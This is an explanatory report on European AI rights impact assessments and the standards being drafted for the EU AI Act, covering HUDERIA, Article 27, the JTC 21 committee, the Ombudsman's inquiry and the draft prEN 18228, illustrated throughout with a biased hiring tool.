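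HUDERIA is voluntary, even for countries that have joined the Council's treaty on AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, a team describes the system and the people it may affect. It looks for risk factors in how others will use the system, how developers built it and how the deployer will run it. It then maps possible harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and decides how much more work the system needs.
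2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team seeks the views of people whom the system may affect.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it re-examines the possible harms, works out how they could occur and grades them.
4. In the mitigation plan, it chooses measures, assigns responsibility for them and, where appropriate, sets out how people can get a remedy.

The team can stop after the first element if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or if it abandons the system as incompatible with those rights. Otherwise it keeps reviewing the assessment until the system is retired.

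The supporting lists include two recruitment tools. One, for the civil service, illustrates a high-impact function outside the usual safety-critical sectors. A regional agency uses the other to sort about 10,000 job applicants a year, which is the Council's example of a "moderate" number of people.

Teams grade each harm on four variables. The ratings in this table are illustrative, with 4 as the worst:

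| Variable | Meaning | In the hiring case | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | A lost chance of a job, worst for people long out of work | 3 |
| Scope | How many people it affects, which groups and for how long | About 60 women a year while the tool is in use | 2 |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier position | A new interview is possible only until someone else gets the job | 3 |
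| Probability | How likely the harm is | The gap has already appeared | 4 |

The Council does not prescribe a rating scale or a formula. Teams may combine the variables with numbers, a matrix, fixed rules or judgement, and this choice can decide the result. For example, these four ratings average 3 out of 4, which looks high, but multiplying them gives 72 out of a possible 256, or 28%, which looks low.

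The same problem arises within a single variable. The Council wants teams to consider a group's exposure, meaning the share of the group that suffers the harm. Exposure is 1.5% if the group is all 4,000 women who applied, but 15% if it is only the 400 who would have been interviewed had interview rates been equal.

HUDERIA is firmer on remedies. The Council suggests avoiding harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them. The employer would ideally correct the scoring rule before launch. If it found the fault later, it could have recruiters check the ranking and offer new interviews to applicants whom the tool had wrongly rejected. It would pay compensation only as a last resort. ICT4Peace's article on the method, *HUDERIA*, similarly gives adjusting the algorithm and adding human oversight as responses to a biased hiring system.

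### The fundamental rights impact assessment in the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42005 and HUDERIA are voluntary. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, by contrast, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. The duty applies to:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring but not critical infrastructure
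- any deployer that uses high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance

A city council that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants would therefore have to do the assessment, but a private retailer using the same tool would not, even if it received ten times as many applications.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must then identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how humans will oversee the system, and plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment,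 including one by the provider. This saves work but could mislead a council that interviews one applicant in ten if the provider's figures come from a customer that interviews half of its applicants.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticizes this list because deployers describe a system's use and risks of harm, and so assess its effect on rights only indirectly. A council could record "fewer interviews for women" as a harm without asking whether it amounts to discrimination. A template that required deployers to name the right at stake could partly solve this.

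The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, has drafted such a questionnaire with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft opened for comment on 16 November 2026, with a deadline of 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the Commission plans to put it online.

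The impact assessment duty in Article 27 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in late July that the amendments were in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a later date, August 2028, for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, but Article 27 doesn't cover those systems.

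EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, describes the amendments as a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The delay does weaken safeguards here, because a city council can start using a hiring tool without this assessment for 16 more months. But the council will usually still need a data protection impact assessment, so it couldn't ignore its applicants altogether.

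Deployers that want to start early can use several guides. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases and is mainly for public authorities. In October 2026, Catalonia's data protection authority released a free tool that lets users rate four risk indicators for each affected right, as Rijo reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026).

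*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, though it isn't official EU guidance. Researchers grade likelihood and severity at four levels for each right (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). They don't use numeric scores or average across rights. Unlike in Canada's questionnaire, a serious discrimination problem is therefore still rated serious even if the tool has no privacy problems.

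### Consulting the people affected

An employer could follow any of these three methods without speaking to any applicants. ISO and IEC recommend liaising with interested parties who can contribute, but the examples in the final draft are mostly insiders, such as developers, sales staff, lawyers and labour representatives. Labour representatives speak for the firm's existing employees. CMS adds that a good assessment includes consulting users and vulnerable groups, but this too is only advice.

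HUDERIA has the most detailed consultation process, but the team may decide whether to use it. A team that uses it identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the system. Team members then consider how their own background and position limit what they notice. Recruiters who have never been unemployed, for example, might realise that they don't know what a long gap in a CV usually means. The team then sets aims for the consultation and chooses a method.

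Article 27 does not require deployers to consult, although the AI Act's preamble encourages them to involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article's limited scope and weak procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. The GDPR is slightly stronger, since it requires organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate". DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, has a heading in its data protection part for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses.

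Consultation takes time, and it isn't always clear whom to ask. Rejected applicants have moved on, future ones are unknown, and an advocacy group may not represent either. The Council of Europe accepts that resources, deadlines and the difficulty of reaching isolated groups can affect the choice of method. These are good reasons to keep a consultation small when little is at stake, but weaker reasons to skip it for a tool that affects 10,000 people a year, because a few dozen conversations would take far less time than the tool saves.

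Which applicants the employer talks to matters more than how many. Suppose 5% of applicants have a disability that makes the online form hard to use. If the employer speaks to 20 randomly chosen applicants, it has a 64% chance of meeting at least one with such a disability, and it would need to speak to about 60 to raise that chance to 95%. A single call to a disability organisation might reveal the problem sooner, which supports the Council's advice to seek out the people most at risk.

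Even a good consultation gives applicants no power over the decision, because the employer can hear them explain the harm and still change nothing. Requiring the employer to publish applicants' main concerns with its answers would help, as US agencies do with comments on environmental studies. HUDERIA comes close to this, since the Council suggests that organisations publish their findings and plans, but again only as guidance.

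### Setting benefits against harms

Assessors often record benefits as well as harms, which raises the question of whether benefits can cancel out harms. In the hiring case, the employer holds 1,000 interviews whatever the tool does, so each interview that women lose goes to a man. Women get 60 fewer interviews and men get 60 more, so the net effect on applicants is zero. Any unfair division of a fixed number of interviews would therefore pass a test based on the net effect.

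ISO and IEC want organisations to document both benefits and harms, and CMS adds that they should record how different objectives interact. The public text has no rule on whether the 900 hours saved by recruiters can justify the 60 interviews lost by women, so an employer could conclude that they do without contradicting it.

HUDERIA teams weigh benefits against risks. The Council provides a set of "zero questions" for deciding whether to build or use a system at all. Teams consider whether existing methods would solve the problem better, how much risk AI would add to the current situation, and whether the impacts would be fair across groups. They can also count wider social benefits. Separately, they decide whether the use is incompatible with human rights, and if it is, the system should not go ahead, however useful it is.

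An Article 27 assessment lists risks of harm but has no entry for benefits, so the deployer can't use it to offset one against the other. A council could still weigh them elsewhere, for example in its business case. European human rights law also limits which interferences with rights any benefit can justify.

Weighing benefits against harms should sometimes be allowed. A hospital might use AI to read scans and, for every 10,000 patients, find 30 more cancers but perform 200 unnecessary biopsies. Many patients would accept that, because each of them could be one of the 30. The hiring tool, by contrast, saves the employer time while the women bear the loss, and none of them could have gained from the gap.

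An assessor should therefore record benefits and harms separately for each group, and check whether the people harmed could also benefit. It also helps to ask whether the organisation could get the same benefit with less harm. If the vendor can correct the scoring rule, the employer can keep nearly all of the 900 hours it saves without the shortfall, so the time saved does not justify leaving the rule unchanged.

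## European officials and the standards for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in broad terms. A company that sells a hiring tool must manage the risks to applicants' fundamental rights and make the tool appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. EU legislators have written many product laws this way since 1985, leaving the technical details to European standards. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, therefore has a large influence on what the Act will mean in practice. European Commission officials follow the committee's work and check the results, but they don't write the standards.

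### From a request to legal effect

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation lays down most of the procedure:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European organisations, which are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. The request specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. If the organisations accept, their experts draft the standards. During the public enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
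3. The Commission checks whether each finished standard satisfies the request and the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. For the AI Act, an annex to each standard will show which clauses cover which legal requirements.
5. Companies that follow the cited standard then have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can object formally if it thinks the standard falls short. The Commission then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it.

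Without the presumption, the hiring vendor would have to show that its risk management complies with the Act. If the vendor follows a cited standard, the regulator has to show that it doesn't comply, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the AI standards. The presumption covers only the requirements in the annex, so a vendor that follows a standard on data quality still has to show that it meets the requirements on human oversight.

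Companies may prove compliance without using a harmonised standard, but in practice a standard can be the only workable route. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter from the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions, makes this point about product safety law in general. The AI Act also gives some companies a financial reason to use the standards. Under Article 43, a firm that sells high-risk face recognition software may do its own conformity assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute for them. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment. A hiring vendor does its own assessment either way, so the main benefit it gets from the standards is legal certainty.

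Article 41 lets the Commission write official substitutes, called "common specifications", if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, such as ones that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and expect none within a reasonable time. Common specifications give companies the same presumption of conformity as the standards would, and everyone could read them for free because the Commission would publish them as EU law. But officials would have to make technical choices about products they have never built.

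The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it wasn't planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 22 May 2023, the Commission requested standards in ten areas by 30 April 2025: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

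Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law at that point. The first request covered the technical areas in the proposed law, according to the preamble to the European Commission's second request. The early start made sense because the Act did not come into force until August 2024, nine months before the deadline. It also meant experts spent more than a year writing detailed requirements for a law whose wording kept changing.

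CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its first request with one based on the final Act. The new request covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts who were already active could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the enquiry vote could be published without a final vote. This could save months, but the final vote lets national bodies see how the drafters handled their comments. Without it, a charity that had persuaded its national body to ask for a change might not learn the outcome until the standard was published.

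EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. At the hiring vendor, for example, someone would have to collect customers' reports of gaps between men's and women's interview rates and make sure engineers investigated them. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, came later.

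The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed making their start depend on the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The proposal also set final dates in December 2027 and August 2028, when the duties would begin even if the standards were still missing.

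The legislators kept those dates but dropped the link to the standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. These were the changes:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
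| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators' reasons included late standards, the lack of guidance and common specifications, and delays by member states in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

Fixed dates are probably better than the Commission's proposal, under which slower work in JTC 21 could have postponed the duties until the final dates at the latest. Many of the committee's experts work for companies that will have to comply, and those companies could have benefited from a delay even if nobody caused it deliberately. With fixed dates, those companies gain nothing from late standards unless they expect the legislators to postpone the law again.

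The extra time matters more because of an exemption for systems already on the market. A vendor that lawfully sells a hiring tool to a private employer before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Vendors now have 16 more months to get products onto the market under this exemption. If regulators don't treat retraining a model as a significant change, a vendor might sell an old design for years.

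JTC 21's standards may also influence rules outside the AI Act. The legislators want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law, and they want those standards to build on the AI standards that the Commission has cited. The legislators also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act, but machinery manufacturers can use the Act's standards until equivalent ones exist.

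As of 12 February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act in the Official Journal. In July the legislators still described the standards as delayed. The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first ones in 2026, but it would have to review each standard before citing it.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't enough

Adopting an international standard would have been quicker than writing a new one. European drafters prefer international standards where they fit, and agreements with ISO allow CEN to adopt them in full. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, since companies were already getting certified to it.

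The Commission examined it and concluded that it was unsuitable for Article 17. It found basic differences in what "risk" means and in what the two management systems are for.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the hiring vendor choose its own objectives and risk criteria. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the vendor to have a quality management system to ensure that its products comply with the Act. Under the Act, risk means possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

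The Commission's conclusion is convincing because of the legal effect of citation. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, a vendor could have set its own limits on harm, and a regulator would have had to prove that the vendor did not comply. A separate European standard mainly burdens vendors that sell worldwide, since they may need to follow both documents, though they can presumably use much of the same training, record-keeping and internal auditing for each.

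### What the officials do

Seven officials from DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, take part in JTC 21 as registered observers and counsellors. Five work in the regulation and compliance unit of the EU's AI Office, and the other two are less active. They attend plenary, working group and task group meetings, explain what the Act requires and point out problems that could prevent the Commission from citing a standard. They have no vote and don't take part in the drafting.

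In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed all the drafts. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, it asks whether:

- the standard is consistent with EU law and avoids reinterpreting it
- the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices
- the tests are reproducible and can show objectively whether a product complies
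- the requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources

The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. They plan to use the same checklist for the final review.

These criteria would rule out vague requirements, such as keeping bias "at an acceptable level". The last criterion fits quality management less well. It works for a plug or a helmet, but Article 17 is about how the company is run, so a standard that supports it can hardly avoid covering the company's resources and procedures.

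For many other laws, the Commission has relied on outside consultants to assess finished standards. Problems often emerged late, which led to rejections or further revisions. For the AI Act, the Commission decided to use its own staff, who can warn the drafters much earlier.

The AI Office advises on the drafts and will later judge the finished standards, so its officials may find it hard to reject a text they have discussed with the drafters for years, especially if companies are waiting for it. US banking regulators tried to avoid a similar problem by asking banks to have people with no stake in the result validate their models. The Commission could similarly give JRC scientists who hadn't attended the meetings a leading part in the final review.

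The division of work also assumes that officials can separate legal questions from technical ones. The Commission considers itself responsible for checking that standards follow the right procedure and satisfy the law, but not for their technical content. Legal and technical questions are fairly easy to separate for a plug, but harder for a hiring tool, where a seemingly technical choice of fairness measure can determine how many women get interviews. The Ombudsman's 2025 letter describes such decisions as "broader discretionary choices" that CEN and CENELEC will have to make about safety and fundamental rights.

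### National authorities

National officials take part through their country's standards body, like any other expert, so they may have to win over companies they will later supervise.

The authorities that enforce the AI Act have good reason to take part in drafting the standards, because once the Commission cites a standard, they have to overcome the presumption of conformity in any case against a company that followed it. A labour or equality authority that knows how employers use ranking tools could point out a weak test while the drafters can still correct it.

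The Commission says it has strongly encouraged national authorities to participate, through the EU's Committee on Standards and a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. It has no official figures on how many do. Some member states designated their AI authorities late, so those bodies probably missed much of the drafting. A member state can still formally object after a standard is cited, but it would then be trying to undo a text that companies already use.

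### Counting the members of JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee, citing a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

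The two figures seem contradictory, but the methods differ:

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 committee members | Experts in the working groups who answered a questionnaire |
| Who chose the categories for each person | The researchers | Presumably the experts themselves |
| Treatment of consultants | Grouped with companies | Those who called themselves independent probably fell outside industry |
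| Main result | 55% corporate or consultancy | More than half from outside industry |

How consultants were classified could explain the whole difference. If 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies, that group had about 79 people and the other had 64. If just eight consultants described themselves as independent and were counted in the other group, it would have 72 members, a narrow majority.

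Different response rates could have a similar effect. Suppose the committee had 79 corporate members and 64 others, and 40% of the corporate members but 60% of the others answered the survey. About 32 corporate members and 38 others would reply, so 54% of the answers would come from outside industry. The Commission didn't tell the Ombudsman how many people answered, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

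Corporate Europe Observatory's count is therefore better evidence of who pays the members, if the researchers identified employers correctly. The survey may better show how experts see their own role. An independent consultant could be a retired engineer with no clients or someone who advises a large AI company, and the public cannot tell which.

Neither figure measures influence. The experts don't cast the final votes, and a few people who attend every meeting can shape a draft more than dozens who rarely speak. A large company can pay an engineer to work on one standard for months, while a union or consumer group usually has to divide its experts among many subjects.

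The EU tries to reduce this imbalance by funding four organisations that represent wider interests. The average annual grants in this table are for all their standards work, not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
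| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

Some organisations have more substantial roles than one might expect from the membership figures. Small Business Standards chairs the group that writes some of the most important standards, although its members are also businesses that may want lighter requirements. Other active participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

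The Commission's own evaluation found that EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, a shortage of people who know how standardisation works, and weak participation at national level. StandICT, another EU programme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 individual standards experts. The average of roughly €7,800 each is enough for travel and some working time but is far less than a salary.

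### The case for industry expertise

The Commission defends a central role for industry. Turning a legal requirement into a technical one takes detailed knowledge of how people build and test AI systems, and companies have most of that knowledge. Companies are also the main users of the standards. If the hiring standards required a test that no vendor could carry out, applicants would gain little.

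Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a requirement would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs.

This is a good objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. An engineer from a hiring software company could contribute just as much if the public knew where the engineer worked. Consultants could also disclose which clients they represent, as Corporate Europe Observatory proposed. Readers could then judge whether a weak requirement reflected technical limits or the interests of the people who wrote it.

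Vendors know best how long a bias test takes and what data it needs, but they have no special authority on how many wrongful rejections applicants should have to accept.

### What outsiders may read

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the bodies cooperating in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said what, or speakers' affiliations, without consent unless the information is in the official minutes. An earlier issue of the ETUC newsletter describes all standards projects in progress as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

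Outsiders can still follow some of the work through the work programmes that CEN and CENELEC publish and through JTC 21's public website and newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. People can also comment on a full draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have usually made the main choices, and readers can't see which alternatives they rejected or why.

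In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. DG CONNECT replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly. Five of its officials could log in to JTC 21's online folders, so its answer about the minutes depends on a fine distinction between holding a document and being able to open it on someone else's platform. The membership list in those folders shows only which national body appointed each expert.

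The finished standards are also hard to get because national standards bodies sell them to fund their work. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have complicated this arrangement.

The first case began after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the stone from its supplier, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the latter had the power to interpret the standard. On 27 October 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that it did, because harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private organisations write them. The ruling relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting, supervising and citing the standards, and the Court expected the Commission to subject the work to "detailed monitoring".

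Afterwards, the Commission revised its template for requests and wrote guidance for officials on checking standards. It also began citing standards in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of the series for information and notices. For the AI Act, the Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have enabled small firms and civil society to take part. Such reports depend heavily on information from the organisations themselves. For its 2025 report on how it applies the standardisation regulation, CEN collected much of the data by surveying its members, the national standards bodies.

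In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled against it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that affects them. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law, so a job applicant should be able to request a cited AI standard without buying it.

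The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that drafts, minutes and agendas are therefore not part of EU law. It also says it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first part of this argument follows the Court's reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether people should see the documents. An EU bill has no legal effect either, and citizens can read it while legislators can still change it. The commercial argument is strongest for a nearly finished draft, which some people might use instead of buying the standard. It is much weaker for a list of members' employers, which nobody would buy. Protecting personal data is a better reason for caution about that list, although JTC 21 could publish the number of experts from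 each company without naming anyone.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, notes that the Court's 2024 judgment covers finished and approved standards, and that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

### The Ombudsman's decision

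Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents published, to ensure that consultants disclosed their clients, and to improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had earlier written that it wasn't responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's judgments.

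In its February 2026 reply, the Commission acknowledged that it had to monitor the process and check the results, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the drafting. It also gave the Ombudsman's staff documents to inspect, including some from the standards organisations. In April, Anjinho wrote that this had clarified the Commission's supervision and its efforts on inclusiveness, but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

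The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

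Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's press release of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), reported this request. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and she has no power over CEN and CENELEC because they are private organisations.

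The finding about substantive review also rests on limited experience. The Commission reviewed drafts in February 2025, but as of its reply a year later, it had not yet decided whether to cite a finished standard for the AI Act. A clearer test will come when a standard is finished late, companies want it, and officials still think it protects people too little.

New legislation could go further than the Ombudsman. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on standardisation. Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and change access to standards and the use of common specifications. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and supports the proposal. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, which often takes more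 than a year, so the new rules will probably come too late to affect how JTC 21 writes its first AI standards.

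## The draft European standard for AI risk management, 2026

On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18228, their 71-page draft standard on AI risk management, to the national standards bodies for comment and a vote. If the Commission cites the finished standard, a vendor that follows it will be presumed to conform with Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers risk management.

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a free preview with the table of contents, introduction, scope and some definitions. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a page in an online standards shop, has more of the definitions. The detailed requirements are only in the paid version.

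### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include most tools for ranking job applicants. The Act sets which systems are high-risk, and no standard can change that, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the high-risk categories as the result of an "abstract risk assessment" by EU legislators and the Commission. They judged that hiring tools are risky in general, and each vendor has to identify the risks of its own tool.

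The provider must keep a risk management process running for the system's whole life. It has to:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate further risks that come to light through monitoring after the sale
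4. take targeted measures against these risks

After these measures, the residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". The provider must also set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, test the system against them, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The hiring vendor would have to address a scoring rule that marks down applicants for career breaks, but not recruiters who reject women after the interview.

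How far providers must reduce risks has been controversial since the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required them to do so "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. They contrasted it with European Parliament amendments that would have introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The final Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible".

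That wording doesn't fully solve the problem. The hiring vendor could close the gap between men and women by adding points to every woman's score until the interview rates matched. This is technically feasible, but it could be unlawful discrimination against men. The vendor therefore needs a reason other than technical feasibility for not closing the gap completely. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for appropriate mitigation that could provide one, and argues that controls should be proportionate to the risk.

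### Why JTC 21 declined to work with ISO and IEC

JTC 21 had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, as a European standard. But by September 2024 it had declined to develop the AI Act's standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this decision to "the specificities of the European context".

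The two meanings of risk were probably part of the problem, though the newsletter gives no details. The JRC also noted that international AI standards often focus on organisations, whereas the Act needs standards for products. It suggested standards for other EU product safety laws as a model. Joint development would also have given countries outside Europe a vote on a text meant to support an EU law.

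According to its scope, the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex.

The draft seems to be modeled mainly on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It takes its definition of a risk management file from that standard, and most of its clauses follow the same order. Both standards require the manufacturer or provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but neither specifies the acceptable level.

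ISO 14971 has a section on weighing a device's medical benefits against a residual risk that fails the criteria for acceptable risk. The contents list of prEN 18228 has no such heading, although the text might cover benefits elsewhere. Omitting this comparison would make sense for hiring systems, where the people harmed don't share the benefit.

The enquiry on the separate standard was due by 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards, but began almost 15 months later. In 2024 the working group had set up separate groups on terminology, risk acceptability and the fit with existing frameworks, which suggests that these topics were among the difficult ones.

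The scope also became narrower. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a draft covering possible impacts on individuals, organisations, markets and society, with methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. A revised scope was then awaiting approval. The May version covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. An older Slovenian summary, still on the iTeh page, lists people affected by AI among the standard's intended users, but the May version is for organisations that provide AI systems.

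### Setting the limits first

Under Clause 4, the company's managers need a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria. The provider then sets these criteria for each residual risk and, separately, for the overall residual risk. It writes a risk management plan and keeps the results in a risk management file. The clause also covers the competence of risk management staff.

The hiring vendor's policy might require it to consider equality law, the performance of similar tools and applicants' views when setting limits on unfair treatment. One criterion could be that women's interview rate is at least 90% of men's. The plan would specify who tests this, when and with which data, and the file would contain every result, including failed tests.

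Like Guide 51, the draft ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, so a vendor shouldn't choose 0.90 just because its product can reach it. Annex D covers objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something. The vendor could show that competing tools achieve 0.95, or that courts have treated certain gaps as suspicious, but no data can prove how much unfairness society ought to tolerate.

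To find that out, the vendor would need to ask people. The draft defines consultation, and a note describes it as useful for setting the criteria. The draft also defines "proxies", such as charities, independent experts and ombudspersons, who can represent groups the system is likely to affect. The public text doesn't make clear whether the draft requires consultation, and a vendor could easily ignore a note that only calls it useful.

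### From a hazard to a harm

The provider next analyses the risks. It describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, lists the characteristics that could create risk, and then looks for hazards.

Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it can result from interaction with other AI systems. For example, an employer might connect the ranking tool to an AI agent that automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off. This would be misuse if the vendor intended recruiters to make the decision, and misuse of this kind is now fairly predictable.

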